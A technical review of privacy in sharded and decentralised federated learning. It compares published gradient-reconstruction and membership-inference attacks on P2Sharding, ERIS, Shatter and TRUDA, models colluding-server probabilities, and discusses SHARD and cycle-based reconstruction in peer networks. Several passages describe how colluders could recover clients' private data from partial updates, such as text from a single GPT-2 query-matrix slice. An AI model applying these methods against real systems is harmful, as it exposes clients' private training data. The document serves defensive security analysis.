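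So a model can recover from losing a whole middle stage, even repeatedly. But Blagoev and colleagues do not report how many tokens a single repair takes, and much of the recovery may come from training that would have happened anyway. The method also fails if two neighbouring stages are missing. Recovering the first or last stage requires the network to have run some stages in swapped order during training, which an attacker can't arrange afterwards.

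Perplexity can also hide damage to particular skills. In *On the Limits of Layer Pruning for Generative Reasoning*, Shrestha, Shrestha and colleagues (2026) removed a quarter of a model's layers, equivalent to two stages out of eight, without replacing them. They then fine-tuned the shortened model on answers from the intact one. An attacker could buy such answers as a customer of the network. The shortened Llama 3.1 8B kept nearly 90 per cent of its original performance on multiple-choice tests but only 63 per cent on tasks such as maths and programming.

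Even when they trained directly on the maths problems, its score rose only from 0.9 to 51.5 per cent, compared with 79.3 per cent for the intact model. They also examined a version of Llama with half its layers missing, which its developers had retrained on about 94 billion tokens. After further fine-tuning, it still performed only about half as well as the original on maths.

The damage depends on which layers are missing. When Shrestha and colleagues removed one layer at a time, removing some made almost no difference, while removing others sharply reduced performance in maths and programming. They do not claim that recovery is impossible, and an attacker who fills the gap with new layers has a model with more capacity than the shortened one. The collusion threshold may therefore be well below S for simple classification, but recovering a model that is good at maths may require nearly every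 stage.

The transforms make a missing stage harder to work around. An attacker could otherwise leave the stage out and let the skip connection carry the activations across, but the transforms make the two sides of the gap differ by an unknown matrix. Averaging the neighbouring weights no longer makes sense either. However, colluders who hold the stages on both sides of the gap at the same time, in the same pipeline replica, see the missing stage's inputs and outputs. They also know the transforms at both boundaries, so they can convert these examples to a common form and train a substitute stage to imitate the original. These papers include no measurement of how many examples that would take.

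## Whether reconstruction follows the share: the experiments

If reconstruction risk grows with a coalition's share of a client update, reconstructions should get steadily worse as that share shrinks. If a few well-chosen parameters are enough to rebuild the data, two shares of the same size can give very different results. Researchers' attacks on four sharded systems (P2Sharding, ERIS, Shatter and TRUDA) bear on this question.

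### Three layouts in P2Sharding

El-Hindi and colleagues tested three layouts, or rules for assigning parameters to servers:

| Layout | Rule | What one of eight servers holds |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform | A hash function scatters the parameters of every layer over all servers | An eighth of every layer |
| Slicing | Each server gets one consecutive stretch of the parameter list | One stretch, often within a single layer |
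| Boundary-aware | Half of the servers divide the odd-numbered layers, and the other half divide the even-numbered ones | A quarter of every second layer |

Under the boundary-aware layout, no server holds parameters from two neighbouring layers.

El-Hindi and colleagues used MNIST and CIFAR-10 with two small convolutional networks. One was the LeNet variant that Zhu and colleagues had attacked, which has a smooth activation function. The other, ConvNet, is deeper and uses ReLU. The attacker was a single server with a randomly chosen shard, and the client computed its update on one image. The server used a 2020 successor to Zhu and colleagues' attack. This newer attack compares the directions of the dummy and real gradients instead of measuring the distance between them, and the server applied it only to the entries in its shard. El-Hindi and colleagues varied the shard from half of the parameters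 down to 4 per cent, with five attacks per setting, and ran each experiment three times.

With the whole update, the attack consistently recovered some of the images. All three layouts made it less successful. On MNIST with the uniform layout, even the most successful attack produced reconstructions close to random noise once a shard held less than about 12 per cent of the parameters, roughly the share held by one of eight equal shards. CIFAR-10 images were harder to reconstruct throughout.

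The ranking of the layouts depended on the network. Slicing protected MNIST digits better than the other two layouts when the shards of the LeNet variant were large, but with ConvNet it did worse in the most successful attacks. All three layouts performed about equally well once the shards were small.

El-Hindi and colleagues conclude that keeping a shard within one layer gives more robust protection, but their layer-by-layer test is a reason for caution. On MNIST, the last layer allowed more successful attacks than the others, even when the attacker held only 6 per cent of the parameters. The last layer of a classifier is normally dense, so its gradient for a single image reveals the features the layer received. Slicing gives one server a large part of that layer.

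Fifteen attacks per setting may also miss the worst shard. If each attack independently drew one of the 24 shards at random, the 15 attacks would have a 53 per cent chance of missing any particular shard.

### Reading shard size as coalition size

El-Hindi and colleagues varied the size of one shard but never pooled several. Under the uniform layout, pooling makes little difference because the hash function scatters the parameters at random, so three colluders out of 24 hold the same kind of random subset as one server out of eight. The single-shard measurements can therefore serve as estimates for coalitions with the same share.

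Two colluders can, however, undo the boundary-aware layout. With eight servers, 16 of the 28 possible pairs (57 per cent) combine a server from the odd layers with one from the even layers. Such a pair holds a quarter of every layer, including neighbouring ones. A single server in a four-shard uniform layout holds the same share, and on MNIST the reconstructions from that share were still not close to noise.

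Slicing falls between these cases. Two colluders with neighbouring slices hold the same part of the network as one server with a slice twice as long. If their slices come from opposite ends of the network, no single shard in the experiments matches what they hold.

El-Hindi and colleagues separately tested asynchronous updates as a defence against the attack in which a client subtracts successive models. Reconstruction became harder once shards were on average two updates out of date. At eight updates, the reconstructions were close to random noise even for the simpler network on MNIST, and the trained models remained accurate. Deliberately serving outdated shards had a similar effect.

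A coalition could combine the two attacks. It knows its own shards exactly, so the delays reduce the accuracy only of its estimate of the honest servers' shards. The experiments don't test this combination, although it is the attack to expect when clients also act as servers.

### Half an update in ERIS

Fenoglio and colleagues ran four reconstruction attacks, again on updates computed from a single image, with 200 images per test. They measured success with LPIPS, which compares two pictures using the internal features of an image-recognition network. Identical pictures score 0, and less similar pictures score higher.

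Two of the attacks were DLG, the original attack by Zhu and colleagues, and its refinement, iDLG. With the whole update, both recovered images almost perfectly on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and LFW, a set of face photographs. But their scores approached those of random images when the attacker still had 90 per cent of the parameters, whereas a risk proportional to the share would have fallen by only a tenth.

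The other two attacks allow for damaged gradients. ROG searches for a small, compressed version of the image and then sharpens it with a network trained on similar pictures. GGL searches only among pictures that a pretrained image generator can produce, and it adapts its comparison to the defence in use. Fenoglio and colleagues tested ROG on CIFAR-10 and GGL on ImageNet, and for comparison also gave both attacks only the largest entries of the update:

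| What the attacker receives | ROG | GGL |
|---|---|---|
| The whole update | 0.193 | 0.666 |
| One of two shards | 0.458 | 0.665 |
| One of four shards | 0.514 | 0.675 |
| One of eight shards | 0.546 | 0.678 |
| The largest 10 per cent of entries | 0.228 | 0.670 |
| The largest 1 per cent of entries | 0.456 | 0.679 |
| Random gradients | 0.572 | 0.812 |

Under ROG, halving the update moves the score 70 per cent of the way from the full-update score to the random one. Fenoglio and colleagues describe the pictures from half an update as highly distorted, without meaningful features of the original. But in their more detailed account of ROG, they say such features disappear only at a quarter of the update or less. The scores are also harder to interpret because the sharpening network produces plausible pictures even from random gradients.

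The same column contains the study's best evidence that the share is a poor guide to risk. An attacker with the largest 1 per cent of entries scored about the same as one with half of the update, and an attacker with the largest 10 per cent scored almost as well as one with the whole update.

Sharding barely affected GGL. Its score rose by 0.012 when it had an eighth of the update instead of the whole, while random gradients scored 0.146 higher than the whole update. The most protective version of ERIS, with 50 servers and compression, raised the score to 0.690. That increase is a sixth of the distance from the whole update to random gradients, though Fenoglio and colleagues call it substantial. GGL did not reconstruct the pictures well from the full update either. It could recover nearly as much from one of eight shards, perhaps only the kind of object in the picture.

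### Membership inference and coalitions

Membership inference gave different results on the same system. Each attacker was a single server that saw its shard in every round. The table gives accuracies averaged over several client dataset sizes. The minimum is the accuracy of an attack that uses only the finished model.

| Dataset | Share seen in ERIS | Plain averaging | ERIS | Minimum | Gap remaining |
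|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNN/DailyMail | 10% | 97.9% | 70.6% | 60.5% | 27% |
| IMDB | 4% | 68.2% | 57.4% | 55.6% | 14% |
| CIFAR-10 | 2% | 68.5% | 63.0% | 58.9% | 43% |
| MNIST | 2% | 65.1% | 56.1% | 55.2% | 9% |

The attacker's advantage is its accuracy above the minimum, and the last column divides the advantage under ERIS by the advantage under plain averaging. An attacker who saw a tenth of each update kept 27 per cent of the advantage on CNN/DailyMail news articles, and one who saw a fiftieth kept 43 per cent on CIFAR-10. These percentages may be somewhat too high, because the ERIS figures come from the attacker's best round and the minimum comes only from the last. They still suggest that sharding reduces membership inference by much less than it reduces the share of each update that the attacker sees.

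Simple statistics would predict this. When an attacker checks how well an example's gradient lines up with the observed entries, each entry adds a little evidence. If the entries provide independent and about equally strong evidence, the separation between members and non-members grows with the square root of the number of entries. A quarter of the update then gives half the separation of the full update, and a fiftieth gives 14 per cent.

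Fenoglio and colleagues also tested coalitions by letting a growing number of clients pool the shards they received. Accuracy rose smoothly with the size of the coalition, but it stayed close to the minimum and below the level of plain averaging even when half of the clients colluded.

Accuracy can rise smoothly without rising in proportion to the share of colluding servers. If all the servers colluded, they would have all the information that the central server has in plain averaging, so their accuracy would have to reach the same level. If accuracy is still close to the minimum with half of the clients colluding, most of the increase must come as the other half joins. "Close" is also imprecise, because plain averaging is only 10 to 13 points above the minimum on three of the four datasets.

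The coalition test is limited evidence about reconstruction for two reasons. An attacker can collect evidence of membership from any part of the update, so accuracy can rise smoothly as the coalition grows, even if reconstruction only succeeds once it reaches a certain size. The colluders also pooled only their shards and did not subtract successive models.

### Chunks in Shatter

Biswas and colleagues used a harder setting for the attacker, with larger batches and several passes over the data. Each of 100 nodes trained a small LeNet on 16 ImageNet photographs for five epochs, then sent out its model in chunks. The attackers ran ROG on what they received after the first round, when the attack works best. They knew the correct labels and used sharpening networks that ROG's developers had already trained.

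With the whole model, many of the 1,600 reconstructed photographs clearly resembled the originals. When the model was split into four or more chunks, the reconstructions became too blurry to interpret. With 16 chunks, the average LPIPS score was 3.1 times as high as with the whole model, and Biswas and colleagues could no longer identify anything in the pictures.

In a second test, nodes sent only an eighth of their update. When they chose the entries at random, the reconstructions were blurry. When they sent the largest entries, the reconstructions still revealed potentially sensitive content, and their LPIPS distance from the original images was about a third of that with random entries. This agrees with the comparison in ERIS, where a small set of large entries also leaked far more than its size would suggest.

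Biswas and colleagues measured membership inference on CIFAR-10 by the area under the ROC curve. This is the probability that the attacker ranks a random member above a random non-member, so guessing gives 50 per cent. The median was 88 per cent with the whole model, 83 per cent with half and 58 per cent with a sixteenth. The attacker therefore kept 87 per cent of the advantage over guessing with half of the model, and 21 per cent with a sixteenth. The square-root rule predicts 71 and 25 per cent.

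This seems to conflict with the ERIS result, where coalitions holding half of the shards gained little more than the minimum. The two tests differ in many ways. For example, attackers in Shatter filled the gaps in a chunk with the previous round's average model, then tested the result as a complete model. They also worked alone, while those in ERIS pooled their shards.

### The attack matters more than the share

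In TRUDA's tests, 60 per cent of an unshuffled update yielded no recognisable pictures. In *DeTA*, Cheng, Eykholt and colleagues (2024) present a later, similar system that also shuffles parameters and uses several protected servers. They claim that it effectively mitigates attacks on leaked updates.

Together, the reconstruction tests put the point of failure at very different shares:

| System | Attack | Share at which reconstruction had failed |
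|---|---|---|
| ERIS | DLG and iDLG | 90% |
| TRUDA | DLG and a successor | 60% |
| ERIS and Shatter | ROG | 25% |
| P2Sharding, uniform layout on MNIST | direction matching within the shard | about 12% |

The networks and measures differ, and TRUDA's tests included no share between 60 and 100 per cent. But a range from 90 to 12 per cent is hard to explain by the share alone. The attacks that tolerate missing entries succeed with far less of the update, so each figure depends partly on the attack used.

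Much of the difference could come from how the attacks treat gradient entries the attacker cannot see. Suppose the true gradient has two entries, 3 and 4, and the attacker sees only the 3. An attack that fills the gap with a zero looks for an image with the gradient (3, 0). The true image's gradient is then at a squared distance of 16 from that target, and a wrong image may match better. An attack that ignores the missing entry gives the true image a distance of zero. El-Hindi and colleagues limited the attacker to the shard's entries. When describing their attacks, Fenoglio and colleagues do not specify how DLG and iDLG treated the missing entries.

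This also affects the comparison with the largest entries. When an attacker receives only those, the missing entries are small, so replacing them with zeros introduces little error. In a random shard, half of the missing entries may be large. The largest 1 per cent may therefore leak as much as a random half either because they contain more information or because the attack works better when the missing entries are small. If the second explanation is correct, half of an update is more dangerous than the ERIS results suggest.

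### Untested rather than contradicted

Of the attacks tested in these studies, ROG and GGL come closest to being designed for partial gradients. Both are designed for updates that a defence has compressed, thinned out or added noise to. Neither uses the structure behind the few-parameters view, such as the division that recovers an input from one neuron or the low rank of a gradient matrix. None of the studies tried to reconstruct text by matching the gradient of a single matrix, as Li and colleagues did with 0.54 per cent of BERT's parameters.

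The choice of models matters just as much, because all the reconstruction tests used images and convolutional networks, where the few-parameters argument is weakest. ERIS was also tried on GPT-Neo and DistilBERT, and Shatter on BERT, but the attacks on these language models tested only membership inference. The experiments on sharded systems therefore don't contradict the finding that text can be recovered from half a per cent of a model, because none of them tried to reconstruct text.

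Even for images, the ERIS tests may have omitted a simple step. Of LeNet-5's 61,706 parameters, 59,134 are in its three dense layers. For a single image, a server that holds a randomly scattered half of the update could fill in the missing dense-layer entries from the ratios between the entries it has. It would then know about 98 per cent of the update without colluding. DLG might still fail if it handled the remaining gaps badly, but an attack that ignored those gaps would have almost the whole update to work with.

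With 50 shards, the same step should still give one server about two-thirds of the non-zero features that enter the first dense layer, assuming that half of the neurons are inactive and half of the features are zero. A digit has 784 pixels but only 400 features, so even the full set would not guarantee a recognisable picture. Still, the calculation shows that a server can sometimes work out much more of the update than its nominal share.

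### A test that would decide it

An experiment to settle whether reconstruction follows the share would test coalitions of every size on one system. The attacks would use only the entries the coalition knows, after first computing any missing entries that those determine algebraically. The experiment would also compare coalitions that have the same share but hold different parts of the model. Each attack would also be run with the full update, to confirm that it works at all, and with random gradients, to show what the attacker could have guessed without the real ones.

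An experiment on a language model would most clearly test whether risk depends on the size of the colluding servers' share or on its contents. GPT-2, which has 124 million parameters, could be cut into ten equal slices in the usual order of its parameters, with one slice per server. The fourth slice contains the query matrices of both the first and the second layer, which are all that the attack in *DAGER* needs. The fourth server should therefore be able to read short batches of text by itself, with 10 per cent of the update. The other nine servers hold 90 per cent but lack those two matrices. If risk follows the size of the share, they should together recover much more than the fourth server alone. If they recover no more, the contents of the share matter more than its size.

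Repeating the test with the uniform layout would show whether scattering helps. Each server then holds a random tenth of the first query matrix, which has 768 rows and 768 columns. As with batches of images, filling in the gaps generally requires at least as many known entries as the matrix has free numbers, here b(1,536 − b) for b tokens. This limits the size of the batch:

| Colluders out of ten | Known entries of the matrix | Largest batch, in tokens |
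|---|---|---|
| 1 | 58,982 | 39 |
| 3 | 176,947 | 125 |
| 5 | 294,912 | 224 |

These are upper limits for an attack that completes this matrix alone, and a practical attack would need more entries than the minimum. Under the uniform layout, the collusion threshold should therefore rise with the length of the client's text. One server might be enough to reconstruct a short message, while a few paragraphs would require several colluding servers.

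## How many shards to use when some servers may be corrupt

With more shards, each server sees less of a client update, but there are also more servers that may be corrupt. The best number of shards therefore depends on whether adding servers also adds colluders.

### A fixed number of colluders

Fenoglio and colleagues give a rule for cases where the maximum number of colluding servers is known in advance. Their bound on leakage grows in proportion to the number of colluders, so an operator can compensate by multiplying the shard count by the largest number expected. If ten shards give enough protection against one curious server, the operator needs 30 against three colluders. Each colluder then holds a thirtieth of the update, so together they hold a tenth, the same share the single server held.

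In ERIS the servers are also clients, so a group of ten hospitals can't spread 30 shards over separate machines. The operator can instead keep ten shards and have clients send only a third as many entries, which has the same effect on the bound but makes each update noisier. A client that keeps each entry with probability p multiplies the kept entries by 1/p to keep the update correct on average. The expected squared error is then (1 − p)/p times the squared length of the vector it compresses, so sending a third of the entries instead of all of them raises the error from zero to twice the squared length.

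The rule restores the original bound, so it is only as useful as that bound. It also doesn't protect parameters that stay together on one server. If an operator cuts BERT into 30 consecutive slices instead of ten, many servers still hold a complete matrix, and Li and colleagues recovered text from a single matrix.

For P2Sharding, El-Hindi and colleagues limit what colluding servers can see to the number of colluders times the size of the largest shard. They give no rule for how many shards are enough, but one can be derived from this limit. If a share of 0.12 is safe, as their MNIST tests with the uniform layout suggest, shards of 0.04 should tolerate three colluders, which means about 25 shards instead of eight. This is inferred from attacks by single servers, and a stronger attack would lower the safe share and so require more shards.

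### A fixed fraction of corrupt servers

Suppose instead that each server has a 10 per cent chance of being corrupt, independently of the others, and that all corrupt servers collude. Ten servers then include one colluder on average and 50 include five, so adding shards doesn't reduce the coalition's expected share, which stays at 10 per cent. If three of ten servers are corrupt, the ERIS rule requires 30 servers. At the same rate, nine of those 30 are corrupt, so the rule then requires 90 servers, and then 270, while the coalition's share stays at 30 per cent.

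Adding servers does make the coalition's share more predictable. The number of corrupt servers follows a binomial distribution:

P(exactly i corrupt) = C(A, i) · fⁱ · (1 − f)^(A − i)

where f is the corruption rate and C(A, i) is the number of ways to choose i servers from A. The next table uses f = 0.1 and compares three conditions for a successful attack. In the last column, the system uses coded shares, which reveal nothing to t or fewer colluders, and t is 40 per cent of the servers.

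| Servers | Attack needs 30% of the model | Any one shard is enough | Attack needs more than t coded shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 7.0% | 65% | 0.16% |
| 20 | 1.1% | 88% | 0.006% |
| 30 | 0.2% | 96% | 0.0002% |
| 50 | 0.007% | 99.5% | 4 in a billion |

An operator should use many shards if reconstruction risk depends on the share of parameters that the colluding servers hold. But if a few parameters are enough for reconstruction and every shard contains some of them, each added server gives an attacker another chance, so the operator should use as few as possible. A single central server would have only a 10 per cent chance of being corrupt, but it would have access to everything.

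Both results depend on whether the corruption rate exceeds the share of servers that the attack needs. As the number of servers grows, the corrupt share settles near 10 per cent, so in a large system an attack almost always succeeds if it needs less than that and almost always fails if it needs more. In the earlier calculation for a small digit network scattered over 100 servers, two colluders recovered 57 per cent of the non-black pixels. With a corruption rate of 10 per cent, the chance of at least two colluders among the 100 is over 99.9 per cent. Fifty shards are therefore much safer than ten against the attacks that El-Hindi and colleagues tested, but no safer against an attack that can fill in missing entries.

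The placement of the revealing parameters can matter more than the number of shards. If they are all in one shard, the chance of exposure is 10 per cent whether the system has ten servers or a thousand. The attack in *DAGER* needs the query gradients of the first two attention layers. Putting these on two different servers would reduce the colluders' chance of holding both from 10 to 1 per cent, without adding shards.

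Small changes in the shard count can also matter if the attack has a sharp threshold. With ten servers, three colluders are enough to reach a threshold of 30 per cent. With 11 servers, three hold only 27 per cent, so the attack needs a fourth, and its chance of success falls from 7.0 to 1.9 per cent. Real attacks are unlikely to have such a sharp threshold, so an operator shouldn't rely on the difference.

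With ten servers and t = 4, a coded scheme fails only if at least five servers collude, which has a probability of 0.16 per cent. The upload is 10/6, or about 1.67, times the size of an update. If t stays at 40 per cent of the servers, adding servers lowers the chance of failure without increasing the upload. More servers therefore help a coded scheme as long as the corruption rate stays below t/A, regardless of which parameters are revealing.

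### Drawing servers from a finite pool

The binomial distribution treats every server as a separate gamble. If a system instead draws its servers from a fixed pool, each corrupt server it draws leaves one fewer in the pool. The number of colluders then follows the hypergeometric distribution. For a pool of N clients, K of them corrupt,

P(exactly i corrupt) = C(K, i) · C(N − K, A − i) / C(N, A)

If a system draws ten servers from 50 clients, five of them corrupt, the chance of at least three colluders is 4.8 per cent, compared with 7.0 per cent under the binomial. The chance of at least five is 0.012 per cent instead of 0.16 per cent, because the draw would have to include every corrupt client. With 1,000 clients and 100 corrupt ones, the chance of at least three is 6.9 per cent, so the binomial is accurate enough for large pools. When every client is a server, the default in the ERIS experiments,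 there is no draw, so the coalition has exactly K servers.

Drawing new servers each round increases the chance that the colluders exceed t at least once. If a coded system with ten servers and t = 4 draws them from a large pool in each of 250 rounds, that chance is 34 per cent. With 30 servers and t = 12, it is 0.06 per cent. If the system keeps the same ten servers throughout, the chance stays at 0.16 per cent, but a coalition that exceeds t can read the updates from all 250 rounds.

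### How SHARD sets its group sizes

Stevens, Near and Skalka (2022), in *Secret Sharing Sharing For Highly Scalable Secure Aggregation*, use the hypergeometric distribution to choose group sizes for a secure aggregation protocol called SHARD. What they call shards are coded shares of a client's whole input, not parts of the parameter list. The protocol usually uses two per client:

1. Each client splits its input into two random-looking shares that add up to it.
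2. The clients form groups. Each group adds up its members' first shares using Shamir's scheme and sends the sum to a central server.
3. The clients form different groups and do the same with their second shares.
4. The server adds up all the group sums, which gives the total of all inputs.

If a group has enough colluders to decode its members' shares, they learn one of the two shares of every honest member. To learn a client's input, they normally need both. Stevens and colleagues nevertheless require that, with high probability, no group at all has that many colluders. For n clients in groups of g, each round has n/g groups, so the chance of failure is

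1 − (chance that one group is safe)^(2n/g)

Designers use the hypergeometric distribution to calculate the chance that one group fails, and choose the group size and threshold to keep the overall chance of failure below 2⁻⁴⁰, or about one in a trillion. This convention comes from a 2020 protocol by Bell and colleagues.

In its largest example, SHARD handles 100 million clients, of whom 5 per cent are corrupt and 5 per cent drop out. Each client communicates with only 350 others, which means groups of about 175. Each group has nine corrupt members on average, but the threshold has to hold in the worst of over a million groups. By the same formula, it has to be about 44, five times the average. The rest of the group provides room for packing 100 numbers into each polynomial and for dropouts.

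The required group size grows only with the logarithm of the number of clients. However, SHARD is meant for short inputs. Stevens and colleagues find that older mask-based protocols need less communication than SHARD for vectors of more than 100,000 entries, and most model updates are longer than that.

The groups must also differ between the two rounds. If the same 175 clients were together both times, the server could add their two sums and get the total for those 175 clients instead of for 100 million. Even different groups can leak if two groups from one round together contain the same clients as two from the other. To avoid this, SHARD spreads the members of each group over other groups for the second round, so that shared groups link all honest clients. The calculation also assumes that every client is genuine, so a separate verification system has to handle Sybil identities.

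### Unequal shards and shared operators

All these calculations count servers, which works only if the servers hold equal shards and become corrupt independently. With unequal shards, the worst case is that the server with the largest shard is corrupt. Suppose one of ten servers holds 30 per cent of the model and the other nine share the rest equally. That server alone holds as much as three servers would with equal shards. If an attack needs 30 per cent of the model and each server has a 10 per cent chance of being corrupt, the attack's chance of success rises from 7.0 per cent with equal shards to 10.7 per cent. An operator who plans for three colluders has to add up the three largest shards, which here hold 46 per cent of the model.

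Several servers run by one operator are effectively one server with a larger shard. The next table still uses ten equal shards, but it applies the 10 per cent corruption rate to operators instead of individual servers and assumes that a corrupt operator hands over everything its servers receive.

| Who runs the ten servers | Colluders hold at least 30% | More than t = 4 servers collude |
|---|---|---|
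| Ten operators | 7.0% | 0.16% |
| Five operators with two servers each | 8.1% | 0.86% |
| Two operators with five servers each | 19% | 19% |
| One operator | 10% | 10% |

The coded scheme loses the most protection when there are fewer operators. With two operators, either one can exceed the threshold t alone, and the chance of failure is over a hundred times as high as with ten. El-Hindi and colleagues assume that every server belongs to a separate trust domain, meaning the others can't see its internal state. A shared cloud provider or a flaw in shared software could break this assumption even if ten different companies run the servers.

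### What clients learn from the model

Clients download the whole model, so with plain gradient descent any client can recover the average gradient from two successive models, even if it holds no shard. Suppose three clients train with a learning rate of 0.1, and one parameter falls from 0.50 to 0.47. Dividing the drop of 0.03 by the learning rate gives an average gradient of 0.3, so the three gradients add up to 0.9. If two clients sent 0.1 and 0.2, they can collude and subtract their gradients from 0.9 to find that the third sent 0.6. They can do the same for every parameter, regardless of the number of shards.

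El-Hindi and colleagues note that other training methods may require a longer history of models. With momentum, for instance, each step also includes a fixed fraction of the previous step. A client that knows this fraction can subtract that part of the step and recover the gradient from three successive models.

Colluders can isolate a single client's update only if all the other clients collude. At a corruption rate of 10 per cent, the chance that exactly one client is honest is 2.7 per cent with three clients and nine in a billion with ten. Adding clients, unlike adding shards, therefore protects individual updates from this attack.

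P2Sharding's security model requires at least one client and one server that do not collude with the others. This requirement is too weak for synchronous training, in which all servers apply the same round's updates before clients download the new model. If only one client is honest, the others can subtract their own updates from the total change in the model and recover that client's entire update, even if every server is honest.

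### Asynchronous updates and polling delays

El-Hindi and colleagues use asynchronous updates and polling delays to make the subtraction less accurate. With asynchronous updates, the servers may apply different clients' updates between the same two downloads. Suppose client A's update is 4 on server 1 and 6 on server 2, and client B's is 2 on server 1 and 1 on server 2. If server 1 has applied both updates between two downloads but server 2 has applied only B's, the subtraction gives 6 and 1 instead of the true sum, 6 and 7. This result points in a different direction from the true gradient, and the attack they tested works by comparing directions.

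Asynchronous training can reduce accuracy for some models. For these models, El-Hindi and colleagues suggest polling delays, which work with synchronous training. Each server keeps older versions of its shard and chooses its own random delay for each client, so a client might receive some shards from two rounds ago and others from five.

In their tests, combining polling delays with asynchronous updates gave the strongest protection. But they describe no attacker who tries to put the shards back in order, which may be feasible because the versions of each shard are exact, even if they arrive late. A client that collects every version from every server could count the rounds and line them up. A server could prevent this by skipping versions, so that each subtraction would cover several rounds of updates. El-Hindi and colleagues compare this effect to using a larger batch.

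Asynchronous training could even help an attacker who downloads often enough. In the example, a client that checks server 1 after every update sees the 4 and the 2 separately, while synchronous training would reveal only their sum. The attacker could do the same with server 2, but would then have to work out which values came from the same client. The order and timing of the updates might reveal this. Polling delays would make frequent checks less useful, so it seems safer to combine them with asynchronous training.

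### Colluders in a peer network

In a peer network, the number of colluders needed to reconstruct private values also depends on which nodes are connected. Dekker, Erkin and Conti, in *Topology-Based Reconstruction Prevention for Decentralised Learning* (2025), study networks without servers, in which each node regularly learns the sum of its neighbours' private values. These values can be whole models, and a secure protocol hides each one. But colluders with neighbours in common may be able to recover individual values by combining their sums.

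Suppose three colluders learn that a + b = 5, a + c = 8 and b + c = 9. Adding the three equations and halving the result gives a + b + c = 11, so a = 2, b = 3 and c = 6. The secure protocol has worked correctly each time, but the three sums together reveal all three values. The attack also works when some values change between rounds, provided enough of them stay the same.

Dekker and colleagues prove that such an attack requires a cycle, a route through the network that returns to its start without using any link twice. To isolate one neighbour's value, a colluder has to cancel the other values in its sum. Each of these must also appear in another colluder's sum, which brings in further values to cancel. The cancelling can end only if this chain of colluders and values closes into a cycle. In the example, the cycle runs from the first colluder through a, the second colluder, c, the third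 colluder and b, then back to the first colluder.

Colluders and victims alternate along such a cycle, so half of its nodes are colluders. If the shortest cycle in the network has length 2k, fewer than k colluders can never recover a value exactly. For example, if the shortest cycle has length 12, an attack needs at least six colluders. In a network without cycles, no number of colluders is enough. The proof assumes that the colluders follow the protocol and have no outside knowledge about the values. It also assumes that each colluder has either no honest neighbours or at least two, because the sum for a single honest neighbour is that neighbour's value.

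Dekker and colleagues also tested how often the attack works in random networks. Three colluders with 15 neighbours between them could recover at least one neighbour's value in 11.0 per cent of cases. Successful attacks took 8.8 rounds per colluder on average, while decentralised training often runs for hundreds or thousands of rounds. The 11.0 per cent is an average over randomly generated neighbourhoods, so the figure for a particular network could be much higher or lower.

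The colluders' success rate depends only on their neighbourhood, so three well-placed nodes are as dangerous in a network of a million as in one of 18. Sharding the values would not help if every shard used the same connections, because the colluders could solve the same equations for each entry separately. An operator can instead use existing algorithms to rearrange the connections and lengthen the shortest cycle, but this slows training. In tests of a simple averaging protocol, networks with longer shortest cycles needed more rounds to reach agreement, although densely connected networks still needed fewer than sparse ones.
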